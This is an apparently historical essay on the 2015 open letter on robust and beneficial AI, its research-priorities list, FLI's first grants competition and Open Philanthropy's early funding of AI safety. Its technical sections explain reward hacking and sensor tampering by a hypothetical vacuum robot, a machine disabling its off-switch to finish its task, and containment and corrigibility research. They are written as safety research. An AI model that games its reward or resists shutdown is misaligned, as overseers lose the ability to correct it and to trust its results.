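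Accounts of the letter give very different numbers of signatures, mainly because people kept signing. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 on 11 January. A week later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) gave more than 4,000. FLI's current page shows 11,251 at the top and an older figure of "over 8,000" further down. The later totals are poor evidence of what experts thought, since most of the signatories cannot have been leading AI researchers. The first 70 signatories are more informative, because they included the president of AAAI and the founders of DeepMind.

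The current page also gives 28 October 2015 as the publication date, but *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter for FLI on 11 January, the same date as CSER's post. FLI relaunched its website that October, and its page about the January conference also has an October date, so the relaunch probably explains the error. AI Magazine, AAAI's journal, printed the letter in December under the names of Russell and colleagues. The first ten names there are all AI researchers or founders of AI companies, and Tegmark's is not among them.

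The letter's request was mild, which made it easy to sign. Tegmark circulated it to find common ground between people who saw superintelligence as a threat to human existence and people who felt that the press was maligning their field. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was in the second group and signed. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as rejecting the "popular dystopian vision of AI" because it equates intelligence with autonomy. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that he had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". By contrast, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015) that they had argued for years that everyone should take AI safety and ethics seriously.

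### Questions for economists and lawyers

The attached research-priorities document has short-term and long-term parts. János Kramár and Richard Mallah of FLI contributed heavily to the first draft, and people at the conference commented on it. Russell and colleagues said the document listed examples and was in no way exhaustive.

The short-term part begins with economics. Besides jobs and wages, Russell and colleagues wanted to know which markets AI might disrupt by predicting how people and prices behave. They suggested looking for very complex markets that richly reward those who master the complexity, such as finance and insurance. They also wanted evidence on remedies, including apprenticeships, changes to taxes and minimum wages, and a basic income. Another question was what makes people who do not need to work flourish, such as aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of Qatar today,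 when unemployment so often brings unhappiness and isolation.

Another question was how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain, expensive property damage, and whether a national standard should settle this. Others were whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban them and then enforce the ban, and whether such weapons would make political leaders more willing to fight. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban, welcomed the questions about weapons.

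The document treats regulation as a subject for research. Russell and colleagues proposed judging any policy by, among other things, whether officials could enforce it and verify compliance, how much it would reduce risk, and whether it would stifle useful technology.

The long-term part covers only technical work and has no sections on economics, law or ethics. Russell and colleagues therefore asked how a basic income might help people who lose their jobs to the machines of 2015, but not who should own or govern machines that outperform people at most work. They also didn't ask what a government might do if it alone had such machines, the misuse that Amodei thought so little studied. This is a large omission from a programme meant to serve society, and it reflects the interests of the institutes that had studied the long term until then.

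### Verification, validity, security and control

The technical work falls under four headings, each with a short-term and a long-term version.

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its formal requirements | Proving the reliability of a system that rewrites itself |
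| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Deciding what good behaviour means for a car in an emergency | Systems that learn what people value |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Detecting intruders and malicious software | Containers for systems that might misbehave |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing control from an automated car to its driver | Systems that do not resist shutdown |

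**Verification.** Russell and colleagues suggested building AI systems from separate modules, for example one that predicts and one that chooses actions, so that engineers could prove something about each module and combine the proofs. Modules that learn are the hard part. Learning theory offers guarantees of the following kind: with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that a system has learned will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases. In the simplest textbook version, the system chooses from a finite set of *H* rules, one of which is perfect. Any rule that fits all the training examples then has the guarantee if the number of examples, *m*, is large enough:

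*m* ≥ (ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If each rule takes a million bits to write down, *H* is 2 to the power of a million, and engineers who want 99 percent confidence that the system errs in at most one case in a thousand need about 693 million examples. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, independently of one another. A robot that moves from one house to another breaks this assumption. Russell and colleagues called settings where the assumption holds "somewhat unrealistic" and the number of examples prohibitive.

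The main long-term question about verification was how a system that rewrites itself can trust its successor, a problem MIRI had long studied. The document cites at least six of MIRI's technical reports, nearly all in the long-term part. The leaders of mainstream AI thus endorsed a list that included the research programme of a small institute few of them had paid attention to.

**Validity.** A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For the robot vacuum cleaner, φ could be that the floor is dry and ψ that the robot collects as much dirt as it can.

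The system can fail because the assumption φ is false. If someone spills a glass of water, the brushes clog and the robot collects nothing. The proof was correct, but it covered only dry floors. The system can also fail when φ is true and the requirement ψ is met, if ψ is not what people want. On a dry floor, the robot can satisfy ψ by repeatedly dumping its dirt and collecting it again.

Russell and colleagues noticed that these failures can combine. Suppose φ had also included the assumption that dirt reaches the floor only from outside the robot. Collecting as much dirt as possible would then be the same as cleaning the floor, and ψ would be a sensible requirement. If the manufacturer then releases a model that can empty its own container, the assumption becomes false. The robot still satisfies ψ, but doing so now causes damage. The same requirement can therefore be safe for one machine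 and wrong for its more capable successor.

Proof cannot catch an error in the requirements ψ, because engineers would need to check ψ against a separate formal statement of what people want, and nobody has one. The obvious fix, rewarding a clean floor, is also flawed, because a robot with more options might keep the floor clean by locking people out of the room.

The problem of stating goals gets worse as systems become more capable. Russell and colleagues gave the example of turning an entire body of law into a formal goal. Nobody could do this, and the goal would be a poor one anyway, because legislators write laws assuming that people with ordinary human values will interpret them case by case.

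Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward, avoids writing the goal out in full, but Russell and colleagues expected capable systems to manipulate the reward itself. They compared this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. Suppose a sensor in the vacuum cleaner counts the dirt it collects, and this count is the reward. A simple robot can raise the count only by cleaning. A more capable one learns to dump the dirt and collect it again. A robot that can alter its own sensor gets the most reward by setting the count to the maximum and leaving the floor alone. Researchers now call both dumping and tampering reward hacking. The prediction about tampering assumes that the robot plans for a high count. A robot that only repeats what worked in training might never touch its sensor.

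One remedy on the list was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what someone does and infers which goals would make those actions sensible. The method assumes that the person is roughly rational. The system would infer the wrong goal from watching a smoker who wishes she could quit, so Russell and colleagues also wanted research on more realistic models of how people choose. Russell had proposed the approach in 1998 and developed methods for it in 2000 with Andrew Ng. Ng had already helped to develop one of the tools on the list when he made his comparison with overpopulation on Mars, a month after the letter came out. He and Russell had made progress on inverse reinforcement learning without superintelligent machines, which is good evidence that useful work was possible in 2015.

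**Security.** A container is a restricted environment for an AI system, such as a computer without a network connection. It has to keep attackers out, as ordinary security does, and also keep in a system that may be looking for flaws. If it proves too hard to build a container that could hold any AI system, Russell and colleagues suggested designing the system and its container together, so that engineers can account for the weaknesses of each. People build AI systems to affect the world, but every channel through which a system can be useful is also a possible way out, a trade-off that Russell and colleagues did not discuss.

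**Control.** Russell and colleagues, like Bostrom, expected that a system that chooses the best actions for a task would avoid shutdown. For example, suppose a machine gets a value of 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 10 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first, and disabling the switch would reduce the value it gets by 0.01. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 on average and disabling it is worth 0.99, so the machine disables it.

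Russell and colleagues used the existing term "corrigible" for systems without this tendency, and thought designers might make a system corrigible by changing what it values. In the example, the designers could give the machine a value of 1 for shutdown as well. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 1, and disabling it is still worth 0.99, so the machine leaves it alone. But it has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks. And if the designers set the value of shutdown at 1.2, the machine will try to provoke its operators into switching it off. The solution is incomplete, but a student could work on the problem with pencil and paper.

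Another proposed topic was whether impatience would stop a machine from gathering resources that people need. Suppose a machine can either produce one unit today and one tomorrow, or spend today gathering resources and produce three units tomorrow. If it values tomorrow's output at a fraction γ of today's, it gathers resources only when 3γ > 1 + γ, which means γ > 1/2. A sufficiently impatient machine starts producing today instead, but it also gives little weight to any harm that comes later.

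### The insurance argument

Russell and colleagues made the long-term part conditional on a "non-negligible probability" that someone will build machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future. They thought few researchers would confidently call this probability negligible, because experts had been badly wrong before. They cited Rutherford's remark about "moonshine" and Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Both experts were too pessimistic about technology, but AI has a record of overly optimistic forecasts. Popular Science pointed out that its most exciting applications had stayed ten or twenty years away for decades.

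"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compares the research to home insurance. It argues that a non-negligible chance of advanced AI is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a family insures its house without expecting a fire.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody should study the risks of advanced AI because it is unlikely. If a house would cost $300,000 to rebuild and has a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $300. Most families would pay more than that for insurance, because losing the house would ruin them. The same reasoning favours paying extra to avoid a disaster from which humanity could not recover.

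But insurance pays out after a fire, and by contract, so the family knows what it is buying. AI safety research would have to prevent the disaster, and it might fail. It is more like a sprinkler system of untested design, and its value depends on how much it lowers the risk.

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, more than the world produced in 2015, and has a 1 percent chance of happening. If $10 million of research lowers that chance by a thousandth, from 1 percent to 0.999 percent, the expected benefit is $1 billion, a hundred times the cost. If it lowers the chance by only a ten-millionth, the expected benefit is $100,000, and the money is mostly wasted. The insurance argument covers only the size and probability of the disaster, which are the same in both cases, and in 2015 nobody could estimate how much the research would lower the risk.

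The argument also leaves open how much to spend, since returns diminish as a field grows. Spending should stop when another dollar lowers the expected loss by less than a dollar, or would do more good elsewhere. Advanced AI has no long record of losses like the fire records insurers can use to set premiums.

Russell and colleagues never said how much a "modest" investment was. They also did not rank the items on their list, so a funder with limited money could not use it to choose between labour economics and corrigibility. They had good reasons not to, since a ranking would have rested on guesswork and might have driven away many signatories. Within days, Musk offered $10 million, the first actual budget. Selman gave the only hint of scale, for one part of the programme, when he told Popular Science that defining the problem of runaway AI was a job for "a few people".

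### Reception

Journalists mostly presented the letter as a warning. Statt's (2015) story for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, began with a "sociopathic supercomputer". It described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that the field does not outgrow human control, but the letter contains no such pledge. The BBC reported in a headline that experts had pledged to "rein in" AI research, although the signatories had asked for more research and had not called for less of any kind. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran a news-agency story, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), under the words "Preventing a dystopian future".

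Some of the coverage was more accurate. *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* (Griffin, 2015), in The Independent, reported correctly that the signatories wanted research, though its headline named two people who did not work in AI and its picture showed Hawking beside the computers from the film *I, Robot*. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) listed weapons, liability for self-driving cars and loss of control among the concerns, all of which come from the attached document. Even *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (Walsh, 2015), in which a signatory explained the letter, appeared with a picture of the Terminator.

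Popular Science accused reporters of lying to their readers and called the letter "bloodless". Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage lender's software that breaks privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. An AI takeover, he said, was "not that big of a worry for us". Soon after publication, the magazine added an update admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence, because Musk had just announced his donation and talked about disasters from which civilisation might not recover. Readers of the whole document would have been less surprised, since a large part of it concerns machines that resist shutdown, escape from containers or seize resources. *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (Brustein, 2023) described the tone of the 2015 documents as "predominantly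 upbeat", which is fair to the letter but less so to the long-term part of the list.

Some critics called the programme "anti-AI", a label Russell and colleagues rejected in their conclusion. They argued that AI's growing abilities plainly give it more influence on society, and that AI researchers have a duty to make this influence beneficial. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wrote of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called this bizarre and said that it contradicted filmed testimony from a panel Atkinson himself had chaired. The list of signatories is enough to refute the charge, since it includes the founders of DeepMind and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who were spending their careers and large sums of their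 employers' money on making AI more capable.

That list is much weaker evidence that the signatories feared losing control of AI. Open Philanthropy was unsure how many of them meant to support research on that danger, one item among many in an attached document. But it reasoned that the letter was grounds for concern either way. If the signatories did mean to support such research, their expertise was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they didn't, they had not publicly disclaimed that support in a way Open Philanthropy thought sufficient, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the danger were not paying attention to it.

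Some signatories had probably given long-term risk no thought, as Open Philanthropy suspected, but others had thought about it and were not alarmed. Selman had co-chaired the AAAI panel, contributed to the research-priorities document and spoken at the session on the intelligence explosion, so he had certainly examined the question. In the week the letter came out, he told a reporter that the question deserved a few researchers but little worry. Etzioni also made his disagreement public, and he later complained about press coverage of long-term risk and surveyed AI researchers to rebut Bostrom. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that he had not addressed the real reason for the influence of *Superintelligence*. The signatures do show that by 2015 leading AI researchers would publicly support work on making AI do what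 people want, whether or not they expected a catastrophe without it.

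## The first grants competition, 2015 to 2018

On 15 January 2015, four days after FLI announced the open letter, Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He gave the signatures as his reason, and Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quoted him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Some of the signatories had not gone that far. CSER (2015), which Musk advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

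FLI planned to award about $6 million over three years in a first round of grants, roughly as much per year as MIRI and FHI spent combined.

### From 300 proposals to 37 grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), on 22 January. It referred applicants to the research-priorities document for sample questions and ruled out any project that only made AI more capable. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. FLI expected to give research projects $100,000 to $500,000 each, and a centre for AI policy up to $1.5 million. It asked reviewers to rate proposals by expected benefit per dollar, and to accept a low chance of success when the result would matter a great deal.

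FLI also wanted projects that nobody else would pay for. It wrote that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from DARPA, corporate laboratories or the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American public funder of computer science.

Applicants for research project grants first submitted summaries of 300 to 500 words, due on 1 March. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received nearly 300. The outside reviewers were mostly professors of AI, law and economics, according to FLI's *An International Request for Proposals*. FLI invited the better applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May, and a panel met in late June to choose among them. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams had won, about one applicant in eight. Funding was due to start on 1 September, and FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015)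 gives 31 August 2018 as the end of the multi-year grants.

Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start, in case good proposals went unfunded. Its reasons appear in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) from GiveWell, a charity recommender that had helped create Open Philanthropy and published its early write-ups. Howie Lempel read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, and they concluded that $6 million would leave several promising ones unfunded. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

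The totals reported for the competition are mostly consistent. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1.186 million make up the "about $7 million" in the July announcement. The $11 million in the announcement's heading, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, evidently includes Open Philanthropy's money and Musk's whole donation, $4 million of which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had yet to award. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a third figure, $6.5 million to 37 researchers, without explanation. FLI could reduce or end a multi-year grant at each annual review, so it may have paid out less than it first recommended.

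The policy centre, which Bostrom would run, received $1.5 million. This was a little over a fifth of the total, about what FLI had expected. Four grants for conferences and education came to $448,807, or about 6 percent, although FLI had expected to spend about 15 percent on education. That left roughly $160,000 each for 32 research projects.

Several winners, including Russell, Selman, Rossi and Bostrom, had helped make the case for the money through the Puerto Rico conference or the research-priorities document. Daniel Dewey, who helped administer the competition, worked at Bostrom's institute. GiveWell also disclosed ties on the funder's side, including that two analysts shared a house with the director of MIRI, another winner. In so small a field, it would have been hard to find a panel of experts with no connection to any applicant, and the outside reviews were confidential. But most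 published information about the competition's results comes from FLI or Open Philanthropy, and FLI staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's assessments before publication.

### How the rules shaped the research

FLI had to distribute Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants asked for the same amount in every year of their project, and most projects would start in September 2015. Funding a short project would therefore have left some of the money unused, even though a short project is often the sensible way to begin on a question nobody has studied. If FLI had funded a single one-year project for $300,000, for example, it would have had $1.7 million of the first year's money left for three-year projects. Those projects would have used $1.7 million again in each of the next two years, so FLI would have spent $5.4 million in total and been unable to use the other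 $600,000.

Open Philanthropy's contribution let FLI fund shorter projects, and Lempel helped rework the budgets of other projects to cover three years. FLI also had to issue its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for winners to plan work and hire people.

Universities add a percentage to research budgets for buildings and administration. FLI capped this overhead at 15 percent, which left more of Musk's money for research. If a university charges overhead on the direct costs of research, a $250,000 grant pays for about $217,000 of research at 15 percent and about $167,000 at 50 percent. The cap confused some applicants, who did not know whether or when to negotiate the rate with their universities.

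FLI then pushed budgets down. In an email that GiveWell reproduced, FLI told applicants to expect a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and another significant increase for $100,000 ones. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget," it wrote. Many three-year projects ended up with about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. These small budgets surprised Open Philanthropy in 2017, and it planned to look into them, although its 2015 write-up contains much of the explanation. A laboratory could use such a grant to take on a side project in safety, but the grant would rarely pay for an established researcher to change fields.

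Some applicants considered dropping out because a full proposal took a lot of work for a modest sum. Those Open Philanthropy spoke to stayed in, but some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions left between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that pressure on budgets contributed to this and might partly explain why few winning projects involved deep learning, but it never had the chance to ask the applicants who left.

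A few projects dealt with deep learning. Fuxin Li proposed to study when the predictions of an image-recognition network are reliable. Changes too small for people to see could sharply raise such a network's error rate, and a robot with a good estimate of its own confidence could hold back from a dangerous manoeuvre. Kaj Sotala wanted to find out whether deep learning systems could acquire moral concepts in the way people do. In hindsight there were too few such projects, since deep learning went on to produce nearly all the AI systems that people now worry about. The competition brought less machine-learning expertise into the field than might be expected from its size.

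Giving priority to research on far more capable AI may also have affected how applicants described their work. Selman, who was not much worried about an AI takeover, won a grant to study whether the theory of computation limits how far and how fast machines could surpass people. In his summary in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, he claimed a "general consensus" among AI researchers that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades, though Müller and Bostrom's survey had found no such consensus.

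Open Philanthropy was pleased with the competition overall. It praised how quickly FLI had organised the conference, the number of good proposals on so unusual a topic, and a panel that had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety institutes. Its complaints were mostly about communication and haste. FLI's estimate of the number of high-quality first-round proposals had led Open Philanthropy to expect significantly more very strong ones than it found. It thought such problems arose partly because FLI was asking for money while also being supposed to point out weaknesses in the proposals the money would fund. It thought FLI should have planned further ahead, consulted people who had run similar competitions in AI, and explained more clearly what kinds of research were eligible. It also thought it risky that FLI depended entirely on volunteers and had nobody with public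 relations experience. Open Philanthropy blamed itself for a misunderstanding over the announcement of its own grant.

Open Philanthropy later gave FLI another $100,000 for running costs. Its *Future of Life Institute general support* again mentions some reservations, this time about FLI's plans.

### What the grants produced

By April 2017, about halfway through the three-year grants, the winners had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops, according to FLI's counts in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). These counts are a rough guide at best, since one of the three papers that FLI listed under Russell's grant describes a general planning method that could be just as useful to a capability researcher.

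**Learning what people want.** Russell's grant of $342,727 had the clearest results. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, described a new version of inverse reinforcement learning. In the older version, a system infers a person's goals by watching her act as if the system weren't there. Russell's group turned this into a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only objective is to get the person what she wants, but it starts without information about what that is. The group proved that the person's best behaviour in this game can differ from the demonstrations the older method assumes. For example, a person who wants coffee might open every cupboard on the way to the machine to show the robot where things are, which she wouldn't do if she were alone.

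A second paper from the group was about the off-switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the person. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 1. If it announces its plan and leaves the switch working, the person lets it go ahead in the good case and switches it off in the bad one, so the expected value is 5. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. Unlike a robot that simply gives shutdown a high value, it has no reason to provoke its operators into using the switch.

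This reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 5 − 9*e*, and the robot should wait as long as *e* is below about 44 percent. Once the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, it should wait only for someone who makes fewer than about one mistake in 125 decisions. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, yet people would most want to switch off a robot that is wrongly certain. The paper was still an advance on the pencil-and-paper attempts of 2015, because the robot's good behaviour comes from its uncertainty rather than from a number that designers have to get exactly right.

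Russell also taught a graduate course on the subject in spring 2016, with about twenty doctoral students and five undergraduates, and the group continued to meet weekly. That summer Open Philanthropy gave him over $5.5 million for a research centre at Berkeley, about sixteen times what FLI had given him.

Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 for work on inferring what people want even when they procrastinate, act on impulse or plan badly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*. One example was a smoker who wishes she could quit. Evans intended to check the inferences against people's own accounts of their preferences.

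Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI, worked at Carnegie Mellon University with mobile robots called CoBots. Her group wanted the robots to describe their routes in as much detail as the listener needed. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*, put the grant at $200,000. The Future of Life Institute reported that a visitor may only want to know how long it takes to get from one office to another, and that the robot gives a fuller account when asked for more detail. This is useful for people who share a building with a robot, but it is easier than explaining a neural network, because the robot already has a route and a record of its journey to put into words, and nobody has a comparable record of a network's reasons.

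**Economics.** Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, received $76,318 to work out the best tax policy on the way to a fully automated economy. He worried that automation would put more people out of work, that supporting them would require higher taxes, and that higher taxes would discourage the effort on which further progress depends. Suppose that in a group of 100 people each worker produces 100 units and each unemployed person needs 20. With 10 people unemployed, a tax of about 2 percent is enough to support them. With 80 unemployed, it takes 80 percent, but only 8 percent if automation has made each remaining worker ten times as productive. The tax needed depends heavily on how fast output grows compared with unemployment.

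A year into the grant, *AI Researcher Michael Webb* (Kumar, 2016) listed two courses at a summer programme and no publications, though that is early to judge a doctoral project. Webb continued to work on AI and jobs, later as an economist at DeepMind and for the British government.

Heather Roff's study of autonomous weapons received $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Governments at the United Nations had begun to agree that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but not on what that meant. Roff proposed to define the term and to publish a free database of existing weapons with some autonomous functions. The campaign group Article 36 would take the results to diplomats. By 2018, according to her University of Colorado Boulder biography, Roff was a research scientist at DeepMind and held a fellowship at a Cambridge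 centre for the study of AI. She was one of at least two winners who were not computer scientists but went on to work at a leading AI company.

Oxford and Cambridge were to run the policy centre jointly. Bostrom said it would study the strategic effects of machines that surpass people in most fields, and policies that could reduce the risks. The competition improved on the research-priorities document by including these subjects, which the document's long-term section had left out.

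AI Impacts, a small project run by Katja Grace of MIRI, received $49,310, a thirtieth of the policy centre's grant, to study when human-level AI might arrive. Its first projects included comparing the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers, and looking for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies as a guide to whether one might happen in AI. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that this grant and $8,700 from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, and that the project no longer urgently needed money.

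The competition also funded efforts to bring new people into the field, including a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt ran at a major conference, the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning. The workshop introduced the subject to machine-learning researchers, whom the research grants had mostly missed, and Open Philanthropy thought it had helped.

FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. At least one later award went to a 2015 winner, Stefano Ermon of Stanford. FLI's *Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists a $100,000 grant to extend inverse reinforcement learning to settings where several systems interact and designers have to balance individual gain against the good of the group. The 2015 rules allowed each applicant only one full proposal, so this grant almost certainly came from another round.

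### What would have happened without the money

In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy sorted most of the projects into groups. It avoided naming the projects so as not to damage anyone's reputation. It had low confidence in its judgements because it had not evaluated the projects in depth. One group consisted of people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff had ties to the movement.

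| Group | Grants | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without the competition; might have funded them itself |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway; unlikely to have funded them itself |
| Effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
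| Training in reasoning skills | 2 | Likely to be valuable; it later funded both recipients |

If the groups don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 grants and leave out the other eight. The competition set out to fund projects that nobody else would, but Open Philanthropy clearly described only nine as unlikely to have happened without it. The count rises to thirteen, about a third of the total, if Open Philanthropy meant that description to apply to the first group as well.

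The policy centre was probably in one of the two groups that Open Philanthropy thought more likely to have gone ahead anyway. If so, the largest grant was among those that made the least difference. But the "similar work" could have been much smaller without the $1.5 million, and Bostrom's institute was facing the end of its two main grants in 2016.

When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute to the competition, about eight of the projects that eventually won grants were below the cut-off for funding. After a year, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought the competition would have been very unlikely to fund these projects without its money. By 2017 it thought that FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other projects' budgets. In that case, part of Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 went into larger grants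 for projects that would have won regardless, which was still useful because budgets were so small.

Advice may have mattered as much as money. Amodei sat on the first-round review panel and argued for eleven proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have failed. Ten reached the second round, and four of those won grants. Lempel concluded that the involvement had been worth the money, but he was less sure it had been worth the large amount of time he put in.

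Even a project that needed the grant may have added little to safety. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was more worried about researchers who described their existing work as safety research and carried on as before. FLI had already warned applicants against "fishing for money" and said it would neither fund nor renew such projects. However, it is hard to distinguish relabelled work from useful safety research. André Platzer proposed to extend a verification tool that he had already used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, so that it could handle systems with more AI in them. The proposal continued his earlier research, as can be expected when a field recruits experts from neighbouring subjects, but it was also the kind of work that the research-priorities document had asked for.

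The wider effects are harder still to attribute. An NSF official contacted Russell while preparing a call for proposals, and Russell argued successfully for wording similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy understood that the official had made contact partly because of the open letter, but did not know whether the competition had played any role. It suspected a link between the competition and a DARPA programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence. It also thought getting AI researchers to consider safety, and making the subject more respectable, might be among the competition's main benefits. Open Philanthropy claimed little of the credit for these effects, since FLI would have held the competition anyway.

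## Open Philanthropy's decision to fund the field

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had long thought that the risks of advanced AI were important and neglected, but he doubted that anyone could do much about them yet. His staff first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had responded so little to arguments about these risks. They paused this work when they heard about FLI's Puerto Rico conference, which Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for them.

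In a March 2015 review of its priorities, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". The open letter had convinced its staff that many experts saw real risks in AI and thought useful research on them was already possible. Even so, Open Philanthropy placed AI only in a second tier of priorities, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms and below biosecurity. Musk's $10 million had made it hard to tell how much room remained for other donors. Later that year, Open Philanthropy said it also worried that other people might do the most important work once the dangers were easier to see, which would make early efforts redundant.

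There was no shortage of interest, though, as applicants to FLI's grants competition had asked for nearly $100 million in total. By September, Open Philanthropy had raised the priority of AI and was considering a full-time hire, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015). Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* lists AI risk as a major priority for 2016, with Daniel Dewey working on it full-time and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead giving it significant time.

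### Karnofsky's case in 2016

Open Philanthropy chose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. In a 2016 post for the organization, Karnofsky rated AI risk extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and "reasonable" on tractability.

The importance came mostly from what he called transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition, to help people judge later whether it had arrived. Any one of these would count:

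- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without help, to develop a technology that causes such a change.
- AI systems that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI that is itself the main cause of such a change.

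This is broader than superintelligence, since even a narrow system might qualify if it sped up research enough.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10 percent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 percent. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given an earlier date, with a median of 2024 for a 10 percent chance of machines that could do most human jobs. But he thought respondents to such surveys had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah about which technical problems remained. All three were close friends of his and early in their careers, and he warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers.

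The 10 percent is the chance that transformative AI would be developed, not that it would cause a disaster. Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, and he had the rough impression that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would try to prevent one. He compared the expected value of working on AI with that of Open Philanthropy's most ambitious ideas for American policy, which might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A cause with a 10 percent chance of mattering needs stakes ten times as high to compete with one that is certain to matter, and Karnofsky thought the stakes of transformative AI were more than high enough.

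He was most concerned about misuse, for example by authoritarian governments or terrorists, and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality because he expected them to develop gradually, be less extreme and attract more attention from others. The 2015 letter's research list had opened with economics, so Open Philanthropy was taking up only part of it.

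On neglectedness, Karnofsky argued that the field of AI research was large and growing but gave researchers little incentive to think about risk. Musk had moved his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He admitted that the big laboratories might do all the relevant research themselves, which would make his plans unnecessary.

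His staff also looked for critics. They asked 35 AI researchers to talk and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive. This is mild evidence at best, because most of the 25 had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent researchers who were probably very sceptical had declined to talk.

### Would early work be irrelevant?

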